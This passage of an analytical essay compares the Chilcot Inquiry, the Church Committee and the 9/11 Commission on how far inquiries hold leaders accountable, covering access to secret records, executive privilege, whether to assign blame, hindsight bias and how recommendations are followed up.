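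At home, the agencies had used secret methods against people who were not foreign enemies. The FBI ran a long programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt and discredit groups it considered a threat to the social order. Its targets included Martin Luther King and opponents of the Vietnam War. The National Security Agency monitored messages entering and leaving the country. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* adds that the CIA opened mail and gave American citizens LSD in brainwashing experiments, and that one of the National Security Agency's watch lists included Church himself. The committee's final report, published in April 1976, blamed no single party or president. It concluded that the agencies had undermined citizens' constitutional rights mainly because nobody had applied the usual checks and balances to them.

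### Who gave the orders?

The committee could not establish whether any president had authorised an assassination. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson were dead, as were other senior officials, and surviving witnesses often remembered little until they saw old documents. But the main obstacle was a practice called plausible deniability. It began as a way to hide American involvement in covert operations from other countries. Officials then extended it inside the government, keeping explicit knowledge of operations from the president and his advisers so that they could truthfully deny having it. As a result, people used hints both to ask for action and to report what they had done.

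The Lumumba case shows how this made the evidence ambiguous. On 18 August 1960, Eisenhower spoke strongly about Lumumba at a National Security Council meeting. Robert Johnson, an official who was present, testified that he had understood the president to order an assassination. Others at the council's meetings remembered no such order, and the minutes do not settle whether he gave one. A week later, the committee that approved covert operations agreed not to rule out any activity that might help in "getting rid of" Lumumba. The next day Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, cabled the Congo that people "in high quarters" regarded Lumumba's "removal" as urgent. The Church Committee thought this sequence was enough to reasonably infer that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but too ambiguous for a finding that he had.

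The evidence on Castro was weaker. Richard Bissell, who ran covert operations until early 1962, said he had told Dulles about the gangsters "circumlocutiously" and assumed Dulles had told the presidents in the same way. Helms, who succeeded Bissell, took "get rid of Castro" as permission to kill him. John McCone, who followed Dulles as director, thought such phrases meant replacing the Cuban government. One senator reminded Helms of Henry II asking who would rid him of Thomas Becket, and Helms agreed that this was typical of how such things were said. He added that he and his colleagues felt they "were hired out to keep those things out of the oval office".

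Of the five cases, only the Chilean one took place under a president who was still alive, Richard Nixon, and the committee had not been able to question him by the time it reported. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, testified that he had called off the coup plans on 15 October 1970, a week before the attack on Schneider. Thomas Karamessines, a senior CIA official, testified that the effort never really ended. The CIA's record of the meeting on 15 October contains support for both men. The participants decided to restrain one plotter, but Kissinger also told the agency to keep up the pressure on Salvador Allende, the incoming president. The next day, the CIA wrote in a cable that Allende's overthrow by a coup was "firm and continuing policy". Karamessines also recalled Nixon urging him in a conversation that month to stop Allende. If the conversation took place after 15 October,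 it would support the CIA's account, but the committee did not have Nixon's or Kissinger's calendars, which might have dated it.

Deniability leaves an inquiry with much the same record whether a president gave an order and hid it or his subordinates acted without one. The committee accepted that either could have happened, but held that a president bears ultimate responsibility in both cases, and that these presidents should have known about the assassination plots even if they did not. It called this a demanding standard. The standard removes much of the benefit of arranging not to be told, but it also produces the same finding against a president who was careless and one who ordered a killing.

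Deniability also weakens the claim of necessity, which assumes that somebody weighed the act against the alternatives. William Harvey, who ran the gangster plot from 1962, told the committee that April of that year was too early to inform McCone, because the plan was not far enough advanced, and that August was too late, because he had by then decided to end it. Helms said that he would have told McCone if he had thought the plot would "go anyplace". An official who doubts that a killing will work can hardly call it necessary, and McCone, who might have asked about alternatives, testified that he did not know about the plot.

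### The answer to Doolittle

The Church Committee accepted that fear of communism explained the assassination plots and that the plotters believed they were serving their country, but it gave three reasons why this did not justify them. First, no imminent danger had required the plots. Of the targeted leaders, only Castro had ever posed a physical threat to the United States, and only during the missile crisis of October 1962. The attempts on his life had begun long before then, and policymakers did not propose killing him during the crisis itself. Second, the committee refused to judge American conduct by the standards of totalitarian states, because the struggle was about how the United States differed from them. Third, it argued that such plots almost always become public, and then damage the country's reputation and its citizens' trust in their government.

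The first reason is a factual objection to the claim of necessity, and it is the most useful for comparing cases because anyone can check the dates. The committee's findings also cast doubt on whether the plots could have achieved their aim. Analysts had warned in intelligence estimates that Castro's successors might be worse than he was. When the CIA asked the Dominican dissidents to call off their attempt on Trujillo, the dissidents replied that the assassination was their own affair. The second reason would apply even if an assassination were necessary, which makes the committee stricter than Walzer, who thought a leader may sometimes have to do wrong. The committee also quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's warning, in a 1928 case, that a government which commits crimes to catch criminals invites everyone to ignore the law.

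Senator Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, signed the report but added his own views. He pointed out that nearly all responsible officials in Washington had supported Castro's removal at the time, and that it had "seemed necessary, if not vital". This is a fair warning against hindsight, but it shows only that the belief in its necessity was common. Goldwater also asked whether a president should have the right to help destroy a Hitler or a Stalin in peacetime. The committee condemned all assassination short of war and did not take up his question, which none of its five cases required it to answer.

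### Publishing against the president's wishes

The committee gave the CIA a draft of the assassination report in the autumn of 1975 because it had agreed to a prior review in return for access to top secret files. Colby urged Ford to stop publication. Other advisers predicted that publication would have an "appalling and shattering" effect abroad, according to records posted by the National Security Archive (2025). Ford's staff gave him a list of options, and he ticked "that no report be published". He then wrote to Church that the plots were abhorrent but that revealing them would do grievous harm to the country. Church replied on 4 November that people can correct their government's mistakes only if they learn of them.

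The committee removed some CIA officers' names and took the report to the full Senate. A press account, *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*, describes four hours of debate behind closed doors, after which senators declined to vote, leaving the committee to decide whether to publish. The committee published the report on 20 November. Chilcot's panel, by contrast, had to accept the Cabinet Secretary's decision on what it could print. Church could refuse a president because his committee belonged to a separate branch of government and had never given the executive the final say over what it published.

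### The House and the White House

The House of Representatives' investigation, led by the New York Democrat Otis Pike, met more resistance and had a worse result. According to *The CIA's Constitutional Crisis* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2017), Pike refused to let his staff sign secrecy agreements. He also rejected briefings for the chairman and vice-chairman alone, saying that the House would have created a two-person committee if it had wanted one. In September 1975 his committee issued subpoenas and, over the CIA's objections, released a passage about the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The administration stopped supplying documents, and Pike prepared to sue. The CIA's lawyers privately concluded that he had an excellent chance of winning.

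Pike had a deadline, however, and he settled in September. The administration agreed to lend his committee most of what it wanted, on the condition that the president would have the final say on releasing anything an agency wanted to keep secret. The CIA documents the committee received eventually filled 32 cabinets. But in January 1976 Ford used the agreement to argue that Pike's report was a classified document. The House voted to withhold the report unless the president approved its release, and he did not. Large extracts leaked to a newspaper, *The Village Voice*, the following month. Pike had refused to compromise at the start, but he got less than Church did by bargaining, because the condition he eventually accepted applied to publication. In 1977 the House adopted rules that let the full House vote to release classified information over a president's objection.

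Ford's own inquiry, the Rockefeller Commission, began before either committee. Ford appointed its members, and his vice-president led it. A summary of its work on assassination shows that the CIA told the commission at the outset about plans to kill foreign leaders. The commission nevertheless declared that it could not finish investigating this allegation, the most serious one, and Ford had its material passed to the Senate. Its executive director had also agreed with a White House lawyer to limit what the senators would see by omitting material on the plots from a CIA report.

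### Reforms and objections

In February 1976 Ford issued an executive order forbidding government employees to engage in political assassination. The committee had asked for a law making it a federal crime. Kissinger had told colleagues in May 1975 that a law against a president ordering assassination would be an act of "insanity and national humiliation". An executive order is easier to undo than a law because a president can revoke it alone, but Ford's successors issued similar orders. Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive credits the committee's report with ending officially sanctioned murder of foreign leaders for nearly half a century. He made that claim as a warning in November 2025, when the Trump administration was openly threatening to kill Venezuela's president and had killed more than 80 people in boats that it said were carrying drugs.

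Other reforms changed the law or the structure of Congress. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the agencies to obtain warrants from a special court. Congress also fixed the FBI director's term at ten years. The permanent committees still struggled to get files, however, and the Senate's later study of CIA interrogation met many of the same restrictions.

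Critics said the investigations damaged intelligence work. They had a vivid example after gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Greece, outside his home at Christmas 1975. The U.S. Senate Historical Office says the killing drew public attention away from the abuses, but it does not suggest that the committee caused Welch's death. As a precaution, the committee had held most of its hearings in private and used aliases for some people whose lives or livelihoods publication could endanger. It admitted that its report on assassination plots would hurt the country's reputation for a time, but argued that part of the story was already public and that leaks and innuendo were unfair to the people involved.

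The Church Committee's findings embarrassed Democratic as well as Republican administrations. According to the Levin Center, all 14 of the committee's reports had support from both parties, and some Democrats complained that Church conceded too much to the Republicans. Critics still alleged partisanship, partly because Church declared himself a candidate for president in March 1976, a month before the final report.

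That support had limits. Goldwater had opposed investigating assassination at all. He objected that an interim report was tentative, that the committee was generalising about covert operations from a handful of cases, and that new evidence might overturn its findings. The committee conceded much of this by calling the report interim and by declining to find that any president had ordered an assassination. In a separate view added to the final report, Tower acknowledged the abuses and supported more oversight, but warned Congress not to restrain the president unnecessarily on national security.

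## What did the 9/11 Commission's legal powers obtain?

Congress designed the 9/11 Commission so that neither party could control it. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003*, which became law in November 2002, set the membership at ten, allowed no more than five members from the same party, and excluded anyone working for a federal, state or local government. The president appointed the chairman, and the Democratic leader in the Senate appointed the vice-chairman after consulting his counterpart in the House. Each party's congressional leaders chose four of the other eight members.

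The commission could issue a subpoena if the chairman and vice-chairman agreed or if six members voted for it, so every subpoena needed some support from both parties. If a witness refused, the commission could ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court could punish further defiance as contempt. A majority of the members could also refer the refusal to a federal prosecutor. However, Congress gave the commission only 18 months to report, so anyone who held a document it wanted knew when it would expire. The commission also started with only $3 million, a sum Congress later had to raise several times over.

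### How the families got a commission

President George W. Bush at first opposed a separate commission. In May 2002 he argued that it was best for the war on terrorism if the intelligence committees in Congress investigated, because the subject involved such sensitive information. Those committees had already begun a joint inquiry, but it dealt mainly with the intelligence agencies and much less with aviation or border control. That same month the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *To Establish the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (2002) put a bill for a separate commission before the Senate. In the House, Tim Roemer, an Indiana Democrat who later sat on the commission, proposed amending an intelligence bill to create one, according to the Congressional Record.

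Relatives of the victims kept up the pressure by lobbying members of Congress, holding a rally in Washington and speaking at the joint inquiry's first public hearing, on 18 September 2002. Two days later the White House said it would accept a commission. The relatives' demands were much harder for Bush to dismiss as partisan than those of a Democratic congressman. The House had debated whether to require seats on the commission for victims' families, according to the Congressional Record's *National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the U.S* (2002), but the final law reserved none. The White House secured the right to choose the chairman.

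Bush's first choice for chairman, Henry Kissinger, withdrew within weeks rather than disclose his consulting firm's clients. The first vice-chairman, the former senator George Mitchell, also withdrew. Thomas Kean, a Republican former governor of New Jersey, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, replaced them. In a February 2004 PBS interview, *9/11 Probe*, Kean gave this false start as one reason the commission needed more time. Congress eventually allowed 60 more days, although the Speaker of the House had opposed any extension.

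### Recordings from the morning of the attacks

The commission issued its first subpoena in October 2003, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. The FAA complied, according to Government Executive's *Sept. 11 commission to subpoena Pentagon for critical documents*. In November the commission voted to subpoena the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the military command that defends the country's skies. UPI reported that the commission's staff realised NORAD's earlier disclosures were incomplete only after interviewing its personnel in the field. A NORAD spokesman said that the subpoena had surprised him, and that NORAD had handed over 20 tapes and held back another 28 only because they were blank or duplicates.

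The recordings changed the commission's account of the morning. NORAD officials had testified in May 2003 that they learned at 9:16 a.m. that United 93, the plane that crashed in Pennsylvania, had been hijacked. But the hijackers did not attack the crew until 9:28, and the air defenders heard about it only after the plane had crashed. The commission's final report concluded that the military had at most nine minutes' warning of any of the four hijackings. This correction was the clearest benefit of the commission's subpoena power. The officials' version had made the air defences look better prepared than they were, and without the tapes the commission might have published it.

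The commission subpoenaed New York City because the city had gone more than four months without producing the records it had requested. These were recordings of emergency calls and transcripts of several hundred interviews that the fire department had conducted with its own firefighters. In its *Statement by the 9-11 Commission* (2003), issued on 20 November, the commission said that the delay had "significantly impeded" its investigation and that its deadline left no time to wait.

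The city objected that the callers and firefighters had a right to privacy, which was a stronger objection than a claim that tapes were duplicates. In December the two sides settled. The city supplied copies with some personal passages removed and let investigators consult the complete versions on its premises. The final report used these records to show that emergency operators did not know fire chiefs had ordered an evacuation, and that many told people in the towers to stay where they were. The commission could establish this without publishing a caller's last words, so the compromise did little to hinder its work.

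### The President's Daily Briefs

The hardest dispute concerned the President's Daily Brief, a highly classified intelligence digest that the CIA produced each morning for the president and a few senior officials. On 3 July 2003 the commission asked for the articles relevant to its work from the Clinton and Bush years, to learn what warnings each president had received about al-Qaida. According to CBS News' *Deal On 9/11 Papers*, Bush replied that the brief's writers had to be confident that nobody would politicise their work or expose it unnecessarily. If the commission issued a subpoena, he could claim executive privilege, a president's asserted right to withhold certain communications from Congress, courts or commissions.

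The commission's general counsel, Daniel Marcus, later set out the commission's case in Government Executive's *9/11 commission sets precedent for executive privilege challenges*. He said that the briefs gave the president facts rather than advice, and that mid-level CIA analysts, not the president's closest advisers, wrote and delivered them. He added that several officials read the briefs and that the commission did not intend to publish them. The last argument did not fully hold up, because the final report quoted from some of the briefs. No court ruled on the others. Marcus claimed to have set only "a practical precedent", and a future president could fairly reply that voluntarily giving one commission access creates no duty to give it to the next.

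On 7 November, the day it approved the NORAD subpoena, the commission voted down a proposal to subpoena the briefs. Five days later the 9/11 Commission announced an agreement with the White House, and on 20 November it published the main terms:

- Four people could read the most important briefs, including those about threats to the American homeland. They were Kean, Hamilton, Jamie Gorelick, who had been deputy attorney general under Clinton, and the commission's executive director, the historian Philip Zelikow.
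- Gorelick and Zelikow could look through all the several hundred relevant briefs. If they wanted to add one to the most important group, the White House had to agree.
- The readers had to leave their notes at the White House, though they could return to consult them.
- They could write a summary for the other commissioners, but the White House could review it first, to a limited extent.

Richard Ben-Veniste, a Democratic member and former Watergate prosecutor, defended the deal as an imperfect compromise that gave the commission the access it needed. He had himself proposed a small reading group. The commission's deadline at the time was 27 May 2004, and a court fight over executive privilege could easily have lasted beyond it.

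Roemer thought the commission should have issued a subpoena. He had already told UPI that an earlier White House offer "threatened our independence", and warned against repeating the Warren Commission, whose investigation of President Kennedy's assassination many Americans never believed. He thought the commission alone should decide which members read a document, and pointed out that every member had a high enough security clearance. Max Cleland, another Democratic member, also opposed the deal, and some of the victims' relatives felt that the commission had given in.

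Events early in 2004 gave Roemer's side some support. The White House resisted letting the readers share their notes with the other commissioners, and the commission again threatened a subpoena. On 10 February, seven months after the first request, the commission agreed to accept a summary, which the readers went through in detail with all the members. Hamilton told PBS that he would have preferred all ten to see the briefs, but that the summary was enough when combined with the commission's other evidence. The threat of legal action seems to have moved the White House more than waiting had, so the commission might have done better to make the threat sooner. But threatening a subpoena was safer than issuing one, because a judge might have ruled for the president.

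Public pressure secured sworn testimony from Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, which the agreement had not. The White House had long said that executive privilege would not allow her to testify under oath, a position the law professor Vikram Amar criticised in *Executive Privilege* (2004). After weeks of pressure it relented, on condition that her appearance set no precedent. Rice testified on 8 April 2004, and members questioned her about the brief of 6 August 2001, titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The White House had opposed releasing the brief, but declassified it two days after she testified.

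### The summary, 22 years later

The commission's summary of the briefs stayed secret after the commission closed in 2004. Before closing, the commission asked the Archivist of the United States to make its records as public as possible, but neither had the legal authority to declassify the summary. In February 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, reported in its blog post *High-Priority 9/11 Records* that the 7,000-word summary was still top secret and held by the George W. Bush Presidential Library. The board complained that five years had passed since President Biden directed its release.

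The board (2026) explained that September that it had concentrated on the summary because reviewing every brief would have required several agencies to examine a large body of sensitive records. The commission's compromise had unexpectedly made publication more practical, because its readers had written the summary for colleagues who could not see the briefs.

The government released the summary on 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026). The same day, the CIA (2026) released 71 items from the briefs themselves, so outsiders could begin to check the work of the commission's four readers. The items did not appear to reveal anything new about the planning of the attacks or what officials had understood, according to ETV Bharat's *CIA Releases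 Dozens Of Presidential Daily Briefs On Bin Laden and Al-Qaida* (2026). Gorelick said they were consistent with the commission's assessment, but she was judging her own work, and the CIA had redacted many of the items.

Ynetnews' *Before 9/11, the warnings were there* (2026) noted that the public had never clearly known whether a warning about an aircraft full of explosives had reached the president. The public learned only after 28 years that a brief written for President Clinton in September 1998 contained the warning, with the prediction that al-Qaida might fly such a plane into an American city. This does not prove that Clinton read the passage or that it should have changed his policy.

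### Evidence the commission could not test

Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, agreed to an interview only if they could attend together. They met the commissioners in the Oval Office on 29 April 2004, without taking an oath. Nobody recorded the meeting, and The Intercept (2022) reported that a summary by Zelikow is the only known official record of it. Investigators normally interview witnesses separately so they can compare their accounts, but the commission gave up that chance with its two most senior witnesses.

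The commission had even less access to the people who knew most about the plot. The CIA was holding several of al-Qaida's planners in secret prisons, and the commission saw only written reports of their interrogations. It could submit questions but had no control over whether or how interrogators asked them. The CIA also refused to let it speak to the interrogators, who might have helped it judge which answers to believe. The commission acknowledged these limits in its report but relied heavily on the detainees' statements for its account of how al-Qaida planned the attacks.

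The CIA had also videotaped some of the interrogations in 2002, but it never told the commission. It destroyed the tapes in November 2005, after the commission had closed, and the public learned of them only in December 2007. Kean and Hamilton wrote the following month that officials who had known about the tapes and kept silent had obstructed their investigation. The CIA replied that the commission had never specifically asked for tapes. Even if true, this is a poor defence, because the commission had asked for information from the interrogations and could hardly name recordings it did not know existed. By contrast, everyone knew that New York City recorded its emergency calls. A subpoena works best on records that are known to exist, so organisations should also have a duty to disclose relevant material that nobody has thought to request.

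Officials later defended the harsh methods of the CIA's interrogation programme, including waterboarding, as necessary to prevent further attacks. The commission used evidence from the programme but did not investigate it.

### The executive director's conflict of interest

In March 2004 a group representing victims' families called for Zelikow to resign. He had advised the Bush administration on national security during the 2000–2001 transition, and had written a book with Rice, whose conduct the commission was examining. The commission answered that he had recused himself from its work on the transition and had given evidence about it. Kean and Hamilton continued to support him.

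Recusal dealt with Zelikow's most obvious conflict but left him in charge of the staff. He was also one of only two people with access to every relevant brief under the original agreement, and he wrote the only official record of what Bush and Cheney said. The other person with full access, Gorelick, also had a conflict. In April 2004 some Republicans demanded that she resign because, as deputy attorney general, she had written a memorandum on separating intelligence from criminal investigations, and the commission was examining whether that separation had helped the hijackers. Neither complaint shows that Zelikow or Gorelick misreported what they read. But if all ten commissioners had read the briefs, the commission would have had less need to defend the impartiality of these two.

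### Findings and reforms

The commission published its report on 22 July 2004, with the support of all ten members. It found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The CIA and FBI had not shared what they knew, and border officials might have intercepted as many as 15 of the 19 hijackers. Clinton and Bush both told the commission they had understood the danger from Bin Laden, but the members did not believe either had grasped "just how many people al-Qaeda might kill, and how quickly". The members also reported no sign that Bush and his top advisers had discussed a possible attack inside the United States any further in the weeks after the August brief, according to a passage quoted by War on the Rocks.

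The 9/11 Commission's members wrote that they had not aimed to assign individual blame. That choice made it easier for the five Republicans and five Democrats to agree in an election year, and their agreement helped the recommendations in Congress. A 2026 proposal for an AI commission cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent.

Congress acted quickly on the two largest proposals. In December 2004 it created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. It also gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, which Bush had set up in August, but did not let the centre direct operations. Congress also required better sharing of information. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) found that sharing had improved greatly, but that agencies were again circulating more of their analysis only to their own leaders. A biometric system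 for recording travellers as they enter and leave the country was still incomplete. Congress never moved the CIA's paramilitary operations to the Defense Department, a change both organisations had opposed.

Congress was slower to reform itself. The commission had called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional, and proposed either a joint committee of both houses or intelligence committees that would control the agencies' money as well as their policy. Congress adopted neither. The Senate did abolish term limits on its intelligence committee, but a House panel meant to link oversight with spending lasted only four years. The House committee's review still favours linking them more closely, though the committee has an interest in the proposal because it could gain power from it.

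### Strong powers and a narrow question

The commission had much stronger legal powers than Chilcot's panel, yet it accepted similar terms for the papers closest to the head of government. In both cases, selected people could read sensitive records, but the executive decided what they could pass on or publish. The commission's subpoenas worked best on organisations below the president, which had weaker claims to secrecy. Subpoena power would probably have helped Chilcot less than one might expect, since he could already read the notes from Blair to Bush but needed permission to publish them.

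The commission came closest to examining a claim of necessity when it investigated an order to shoot down civilian airliners. Between 10:10 and 10:15 on the morning of 9/11, Cheney authorised fighter pilots to engage a hijacked plane that he believed was approaching Washington. It was probably United 93, which had already crashed. Cheney and Bush said that Bush had approved such orders in an earlier telephone call. The commission found no documentary evidence of that call, although it noted that the records were incomplete. It had to question the two men, who were the only participants in the call, together. It established that the order never reached the pilots under NORAD's command.

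The commission did not examine whether such an order would have been justified, and few people thought it needed to. The Senate had told the Church Committee to study the necessity of covert action, but Congress asked this commission to investigate the facts and causes of the attacks, the country's preparedness and its immediate response. The commission could subpoena tapes and witnesses on those subjects, but it could not use that power to widen its terms of reference.

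## Do inquiries hold leaders responsible?

The 9/11 Commission could compel people to testify, which in principle made it better able than Chilcot's panel to hold a leader to account. Yet Chilcot's panel criticised a former prime minister by name for a decision he had called necessary, while the commission declined to blame anyone. The table compares the three precedents on the four elements of accountability in Bovens's definition.

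| | Chilcot Inquiry | Church Committee | 9/11 Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | Blair gave evidence twice in person and again in writing | Officials testified, but three of the presidents concerned were dead | Rice testified in public; Bush and Cheney gave one joint, unrecorded interview |
| **Questioning** | No oath and no subpoenas, but wide access to secret papers | Oath and subpoenas, with hard bargaining over files | Oath for most senior witnesses and subpoenas, but few members could read the president's briefs |
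| **Judgement** | Criticised Blair's decision; did not rule on its legality | Condemned the plots; did not find that any president had ordered one | Found failures of government; assigned no individual blame |
| **Consequences** | Damage to reputations; MPs voted against a further investigation | A ban on assassination and permanent oversight committees | Reorganised intelligence agencies |

No president or prime minister lost office or stood trial because of these reports, but that alone does not mean they escaped accountability. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He counts even having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a consequence. By this standard Blair was held to account, but only weakly, since he had already left office when he testified.

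Surprisingly, the inquiry with the weakest legal powers reached the firmest verdict on a leader, as the row on judgement shows. One of the 9/11 Commission's two leaders later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart", according to Dennis Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017). The commissioners had to agree across party lines while one of the presidents concerned was seeking re-election. Chilcot's panel had no party balance to protect, and the presidents in the Church Committee's cases came from both parties. Legal powers got people to explain themselves and answer questions, but the willingness to judge them seems to have depended more on who sat on the inquiry and how much its members' parties stood to lose. The evidence can only suggest this, because there are just three cases and their mandates differed.

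### The case for naming people

Many people think that an inquiry exists to find out who was responsible. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) argues for naming individuals even when nobody wants to punish them. He says that blaming only the organisation does not solve the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a decision, because it makes either every member equally at fault or nobody at fault. Officials who expect the institution to be blamed also have less reason to be careful.

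Thompson thinks the 9/11 Commission shows what an inquiry loses by withholding names. The Commission blamed a "failure of imagination", from which readers can conclude only that everyone should be more imaginative. It also wrote that "information was not shared", without saying who should have shared it. Richard Clarke, Bush's counterterrorism adviser, accused Condoleezza Rice and others of not taking the terrorist threat seriously. He also thought the Bush administration had downgraded his office, which had given him more direct access to the president under Clinton. The country needed a better adviser if Rice's judgement was at fault, but it needed to restore Clarke's office if the office's lower standing was the problem. An inquiry cannot choose between these remedies without examining what Rice did.

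Describing the fault narrowly makes it easier to hold a leader responsible. No single person was responsible for everything that happened in Iraq, but Blair signed the foreword that claimed the intelligence was "beyond doubt".

Thompson also answers two excuses that often accompany a claim of necessity. An official who says "I had no choice" usually means that he did not choose his options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for choosing between them, and anyone judging him has to establish what he could realistically have done. The other excuse is that somebody else would have done it anyway. Thompson replies that if this excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and then no one is responsible. His reply does not cover a leader who says that a rival would have done it more dangerously. That leader claims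 to have reduced the harm, which may be true, and an inquiry would have to check.

Thompson also distrusts leaders who readily "take responsibility". In politics they typically suffer little for it, and the gesture often ends the search for others who were at fault. But he concedes that naming people has a limit, because everyone's mistakes added together may fall well short of the damage the organisation did. He therefore wants inquiries to look for defects in the organisation as well, and to recommend that named people take charge of correcting them.

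### The case against blame

Accident investigators, by contrast, deliberately avoid assigning blame. International civil aviation rules state that the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch follows the same principle. Suppose a train driver passes a red signal because a bridge partly hides it. If the investigators blame the driver, the railway can dismiss him and leave the signal where it is, and the next driver may make the same mistake. The investigators also need the driver to tell them if he was tired or looking elsewhere, which he is less likely to do if he could lose his job for it. Prosecutors and employers can still act, but they have to make their own case.

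Public inquiries have the same difficulty with witnesses. Alastair Stark, who studies inquiries at the University of Queensland, told a House of Lords committee that public servants who feel they are in an adversarial proceeding "will be honest but not forthcoming". The Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) records his example of a New Zealand official who was baffled when a royal commission put him under oath and cross-examined him. His only task was to explain a system of regulation, which he thought he could have done with a few PowerPoint slides. Stark suggested questioning several witnesses together, so that they could build on one another's answers. Lord Hendy, a member of the committee, raised the harder problem that participants have an interest in seeing somebody else held responsible, since companies may face enormous liabilities and individuals may face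 prosecution.

Another witness, Emma Ireton of Nottingham Trent University, thought an inquiry's tone depended more on its chair than on its legal powers. Nathan Critch of the University of Birmingham accepted that blame and learning are in tension, but pointed out that the public expects some of both after a major disaster.

The no-blame approach suits accidents because nobody intended them. A leader who claims necessity is defending a deliberate decision, and an inquiry cannot say whether anyone tried the alternatives without saying who rejected them. Unlike a train driver, the leader also usually had the power to change the system. The case for a no-blame approach is much stronger for the analysts and junior officials who know what the leader was told. An inquiry could protect them from the consequences of their own evidence and still name the person who made the decision.

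### Judging a decision without hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A related error is to judge a decision by its result, so that a good outcome makes the decision look wise. Inquiries risk both errors because they usually begin after something has gone wrong, and their members know the outcome.

In a hypothetical case, two ministers are each responsible for a hospital below a damaged dam. Evacuating either hospital would be expected to kill two of the frailest patients, while a burst dam would kill a hundred people. The first minister sends engineers to inspect her dam, and they estimate a one in a thousand chance that it will collapse that week. The expected loss is therefore 0.1 lives if the patients stay and two if they are moved. She keeps them where they are, but the dam bursts and a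 hundred people die. The second minister has a report on his desk that gives a one in five chance of collapse, an expected loss of 20 lives if the patients stay. He never opens it because an evacuation would be embarrassing before an election, so the patients stay, and the dam holds.

The first minister made a reasonable decision and the second made a reckless one, but only the first minister's decision led to deaths. She would probably face an inquiry, while he might be praised for staying calm. A gamble like his would succeed four times out of five, and when it did, few people would ask to see the report.

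The second minister could truthfully say that he did not know the danger. A fair standard must therefore cover what a leader should have asked as well as what he knew. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. He holds an executive responsible for a subordinate's mistake if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if he did not foresee the exact one. How much care the executive owed depends partly on the stakes. The Church Committee applied a similar standard when it held that presidents should have known about the assassination plots, as did Chilcot when he pointed to the warnings that Blair received before the invasion.

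This standard does not remove hindsight altogether. After a disaster, one warning among hundreds looks obvious, so investigators should also read the warnings that came to nothing. They could ask someone who does not know the outcome to assess the papers, though such a person would be hard to find for a famous event.

### What happens to recommendations

Most research on the effects of inquiries concerns their recommendations. In 2017 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, reviewed the 68 public inquiries that British governments had held since 1990. According to Marcus Shepheard's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*, the inquiries had cost at least £639 million and produced more than 2,600 recommendations. Holyrood's *Aftermath of public inquiries "being neglected", warns Institute for Government* reported that select committees had fully followed up only six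 of the 68. But a government may carry out a recommendation that no committee checks. The institute's examples of success, in a press release carried by WiredGov, included gun control after the Dunblane school massacre and the creation of the Rail Accident Investigation Branch after two train crashes.

A more direct count comes from the Thirlwall Inquiry, set up after a nurse was convicted of murdering babies. It reviewed 29 earlier inquiries, dating back to 1994, and found that public bodies had adopted 302 of their more than 1,400 recommendations, or about a fifth. McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) cite this count in *Public inquiries*, a later study for the institute. They also found that the average cost of an inquiry rose from £8.2 million in the decade to 2014 to £69.4 million in the next. A low adoption rate is not always a failure, since some recommendations are impractical or overtaken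 by events, but the higher cost makes it harder to excuse ignoring the results.

The House of Lords committee that heard Stark reported in September 2024. It relied on witnesses rather than a count, and some of them described disasters that earlier advice might have prevented. UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) summarises two such cases. Patients at the Mid Staffordshire hospitals might have been less likely to die if the health service had acted on a 2001 inquiry into deaths in Bristol, and the Grenfell Tower fire might never have happened if the authorities had made the changes recommended after an earlier fire at Lakanal House. Nobody can prove either claim. The committee called it "inexcusable" for a government not to carry out recommendations it had accepted, and proposed a new parliamentary committee to track them.

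The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) accepted six of the committee's nine recommendations. Ministers left the decision on the tracking committee to Parliament and would not commit to new legislation. They promised to publish guidance on running inquiries, but in March 2026 a minister still said only that a handbook would appear "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2026). The government has also set up a web page for tracking recommendations, but in December 2025 it still lacked a full list of past ones. Sir Brian Langstaff, who led the inquiry into infected blood, kept it open after his final report to monitor what ministers did.

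Stark told the Lords that Australia had a better method. After some inquiries there, a temporary independent monitor reports publicly every few months. Stark said the recommendations had been fully implemented every time a monitor was used. Governments that agree to a monitor may already intend to act, and Stark acknowledged that monitors help agencies adapt recommendations. The perfect record therefore probably overstates how well the method works, but the method is cheap and easy to copy.

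### Do inquiries exist to postpone accountability?

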